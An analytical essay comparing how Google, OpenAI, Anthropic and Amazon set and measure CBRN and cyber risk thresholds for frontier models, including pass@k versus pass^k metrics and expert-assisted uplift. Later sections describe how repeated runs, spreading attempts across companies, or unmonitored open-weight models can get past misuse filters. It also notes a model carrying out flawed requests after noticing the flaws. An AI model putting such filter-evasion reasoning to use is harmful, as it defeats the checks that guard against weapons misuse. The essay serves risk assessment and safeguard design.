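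Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks as the risk of models "assisting in" the development, preparation or execution of an attack, which includes helping a person. Google defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In April 2026 it added a lower, "tracked" level for weapons risks but not for cyber risks.

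The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. Google considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. An attacker's gain from a new model could therefore be large by OpenAI's measure and small by Google's.

An expert working with an agent fits awkwardly into the cyber thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the High threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their attacks. The word "including" in OpenAI's text leaves some room for that case. OpenAI later made this clearer in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, where High also covers models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Anthropic's Tier 1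 also covers assisted attacks, but it is very broad. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which people approved the agent's main steps, would fall into this lower tier even though it breached several organisations.

It is also unclear how much human help disqualifies a system from counting as autonomous. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. By September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter. Someone who restarts failed runs and keeps the successful ones intervenes without guiding each step, and in practice an attack may need no more human help than that.

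### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model did not cross CB-2, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. These statements are compatible because CB-2 requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist, and a model can help a great deal without doing that. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with such a specialist. A model that raised the chance from 2% to 6% would triple it, but would add only 4 percentage points, less than a quarter of the 18 that the specialist adds.

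In its summary, Anthropic bases its judgement on the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. The first weakness is mainly a lack of capability. The model extended published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new. When it did, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

The second reason is that the model was unreliable, and experts were already compensating for its weaknesses. Reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw optimistic plans. Its laboratory protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them, and some of its errors would have been catastrophic if nobody had caught them. Chemists found that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, so they had to redo the calculations to tell which was which.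 Its estimates also changed between sessions, so a novice who restarted it would get a second number and have no way to choose between the two.

The model often recovered poorly even after the expert pointed out an error. This is the case in the arithmetic of correction where the operator catches many errors but the redone steps usually fail. The model also carried out flawed requests after noticing the flaws. So the expert had to supply the fix and sometimes decide to abandon the plan.

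The best evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialists came from a lawful exercise in crop protection. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

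If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's reading that access to the model cancelled the specialists' advantage, but specialists may still have been somewhat better. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large their advantage would have been without it. The results were less favourable to the model in a second trial, in which five three-person teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios and every plan had critical gaps.

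The CB-2 judgement depends on whether ordinary experts can correct the model well enough that they no longer need the specialist. The crop exercise suggests they sometimes can, at least in written work, and Anthropic accepted that they may now be able to do without the specialist in a few areas. But Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so the judgement rests on expert opinion of written work.

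Anthropic's argument about user skill is weaker than its other supporting arguments. The company observed that getting the best scientific work from a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision, and that the model's performance fell quickly when users steered it badly. This is a good reason to expect less from novices, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which could hire people with both kinds of skill.

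Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed the CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic training, and treated it as having done so because nothing clearly showed otherwise. Part of the evidence was that the model saved experts time, which is weak evidence of how much it helps less trained people, and the Hong trial had found no clear benefit for novices from 2025 models. By September, Anthropic judged outright that the updated Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, but still placed it below CB-2. Anthropic considered the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons.

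### One success in k attempts, or success in all of them

These judgements depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so it suits cases where an operator can recognise success. For unattended use, pass^k is more suitable because it requires all k attempts to succeed. The average success rate per attempt is the right measure for a mass attacker who tries each target once.

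Anthropic's cyber results mostly use the average success rate. In one test, models had to write working exploits for since-fixed flaws in a version of Firefox that ran without some of its usual protections. Anthropic ran each model five times on each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of the 250 attempts (88.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 in 22 (8.8%). These totals limit the possible values of the other two measures.

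| Model | Average per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 90–100% | 42–88% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9% | 10–44% | 0–8% |

The average describes Mythos 5 fairly well for an operator who can rerun it, but the share of groups in which it would be reliable unattended could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. For Opus 4.8, the uncertainty is about what an operator could get by rerunning it. If its 22 successes fell in 22 different groups, a patient operator with a test machine could get a working exploit for 44% of the groups, even though the model fails nine times in ten. If they fell in five groups, rerunning would add almost nothing. Anthropic could settle this by reporting its existing results for each group.

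Other tests in the same document count attempts differently. In CyberGym, a model gets one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, which involve reproducing known flaws from a description. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points per attempt, about 67% of the maximum, but Anthropic also reports 78% based on three attempts. The higher figure probably counts a point if any of the three attempts earned it, though it would also be higher if some points were unavailable for some flaws.

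ExploitBench also came close to testing what a novice could contribute. In one version, whenever the model stopped early without full success, an automated prompt instructed it to keep trying. Mythos 5's average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75. Encouraging the model without diagnosing what went wrong added little, although a fresh start might have helped more than continuing the same conversation.

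The biology tests show how the choice of measure can affect whether a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at designing RNA sequences, and set its higher warning level at an average score above that of the best human participant. One of Mythos 5's attempts beat the best human design, but its average did not. Identifying that attempt among the eight takes laboratory measurements, so the average better reflects how useful the model is to an operator without a laboratory.

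No person helped the models in these automated tests. Experts did work with Mythos 5 in the crop exercise, the planning trials and the red-teaming, in which specialists probed it for dangerous abilities, but those exercises produced ratings of plans instead of success rates. Anthropic's cyber figures are for a model without an expert, while its most informative biology results come from experts working with the model, and neither set of results shows how much the experts added.

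### Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), an older assessment, had the same division and a further problem. It reported the tests behind Amazon's decision to release the model. Its methods are still instructive, though Nova Premier doesn't show what current models can do. A model met Amazon's weapons threshold if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That wording sets a high bar, since a model that helped one non-expert in ten succeed might not meet it.

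Amazon scored Nova Premier's cyber tests by the share of items it solved in a single response, with no human help. The model did no better than its predecessor on the 40 hacking challenges, though its knowledge scores were higher. A single attempt would usually miss a challenge that the model solves once in twenty tries. Content filters also stopped at least one promising attempt before the model had written its exploit, so the score reflected Amazon's filters as well as the model's ability.

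The consultancy Nemesys Insights had three specialists score each of the model's responses to 120 biology questions without seeing one another's ratings. The model answered 78 of the questions directly, and the specialists rated those answers 8.7 out of ten for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. The specialists graded the answers without adding what was missing, so the scores don't measure what an expert could have done with them.

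To test cyber risks, Amazon's security staff guided the model through several rounds of work on malicious software. This setup is closer to a skilled attacker working with an agent, but the staff based their favourable verdict on refusals and filters, so this too was partly a test of safeguards. METR, which reviewed only the tests of automated AI research, recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off.

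### Whether occasional success is enough

Some developers' statements imply that a model is dangerous even if it succeeds only occasionally. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that models able to work alone for longer were enabling brute-force attacks, which try many possibilities until one works, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Google likewise defines a critical capability level by what a model can do, without stating a success rate. Its testers add software and computing power to bring out abilities that an attacker might find.

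Mass attacks support this view. The busiest Cairn user's agents failed at about eleven sites in twelve and still reported more than 100 break-ins. The view also holds for expert teams that can recognise a good result, but it holds for novices only where software can recognise one for them. In the DNA-assembly task, even a reliable test of the product led few novices to a workable plan. A defender of the view can reply that a developer doesn't know which users are novices and should plan for the competent ones.

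Other assessments treat reliability as the limiting factor, including Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 and Amazon's weapons threshold. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise concluded in February that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks on their own. For weakly defended networks, that conclusion was soon outdated, because Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulation of such a network in April.

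The unreliability of AI models explains well why novices fail in the lab, but it explains mass attacks poorly, because most failures in those attacks cost a few dollars. Its effect on expert teams is harder to judge. Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to help these teams because they can correct errors. However, correcting errors takes the experts' time, and it takes more when the model recovers badly from its mistakes. This limits how much a team gains, but it doesn't make the gain small.

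Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. They therefore think the main defences against misuse should act after the model has responded. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

The firewall campaign fits their argument well, because a second check at login would have stopped an attacker who had only a password. AISI's newer test network, which has basic protections but nobody responding to alarms, also gives some support. In the results AISI shared with Anthropic, no model had completed it, though the best had reached step 21 of 23. An expert might have supplied the last two steps, but nobody tested this. The argument is weaker where organisations don't install even cheap defences,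 as many don't, and mass attackers look for those organisations. It also applies poorly to biology. OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold partly on the grounds that society lacks available safeguards against a new biological agent that spreads easily and kills many people.

### What each view implies for safeguards

If occasional success is enough for misuse, developers should limit who can use a model and how often they can try. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and Fable 5 blocks risky requests or passes them to an older model. Vetting cannot rely on expertise alone, because the biologists with the best lawful reasons for access could also do the most harm with it. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined state might steal the model, which would bypass vetting.

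Repeated attempts can help an attacker get past safeguards as well as complete the attack. Fable 5's cyber filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs. If each run had the same 0.7% chance of going unflagged, an attacker with 100 independent runs would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one through. Closing the account at the first flag would cut this to 0.7% per account. The calculation is only illustrative, because the three unflagged runs may have achieved nothing and a skilled attacker would try to evade the filters. AISI's specialists got single questions past some of the filters within hours, so an operator's expertise can help with evading safeguards as well as with the task.

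OpenAI already considers "repeat behavior" when it acts against users, according to SC Media. Watching for repeated failures should work best against unskilled attackers who restart the same task many times. It would miss an expert who corrects the agent and so has few failed runs, and would also flag many programmers whose software doesn't work yet. Attackers can also divide their attempts among several companies, as the attacker in Mexico did, or run an open-weight model that no company monitors.

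If AI agents' unreliability limits misuse, developers need to know when it stops doing so. They would have to repeat their tests with experts correcting the model, and report how many runs the experts rescued and how long it took. They would also have reason to restrict help with troubleshooting more tightly than general knowledge, because novices are worst at working out why an attempt failed.

People who rely on defences would give defenders the new abilities first. Anthropic does this by offering Mythos 5 to organisations that protect critical software. The benefit depends on how fast people can act on what the model finds. The maintainers of curl, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, had to stop taking vulnerability reports for a month.
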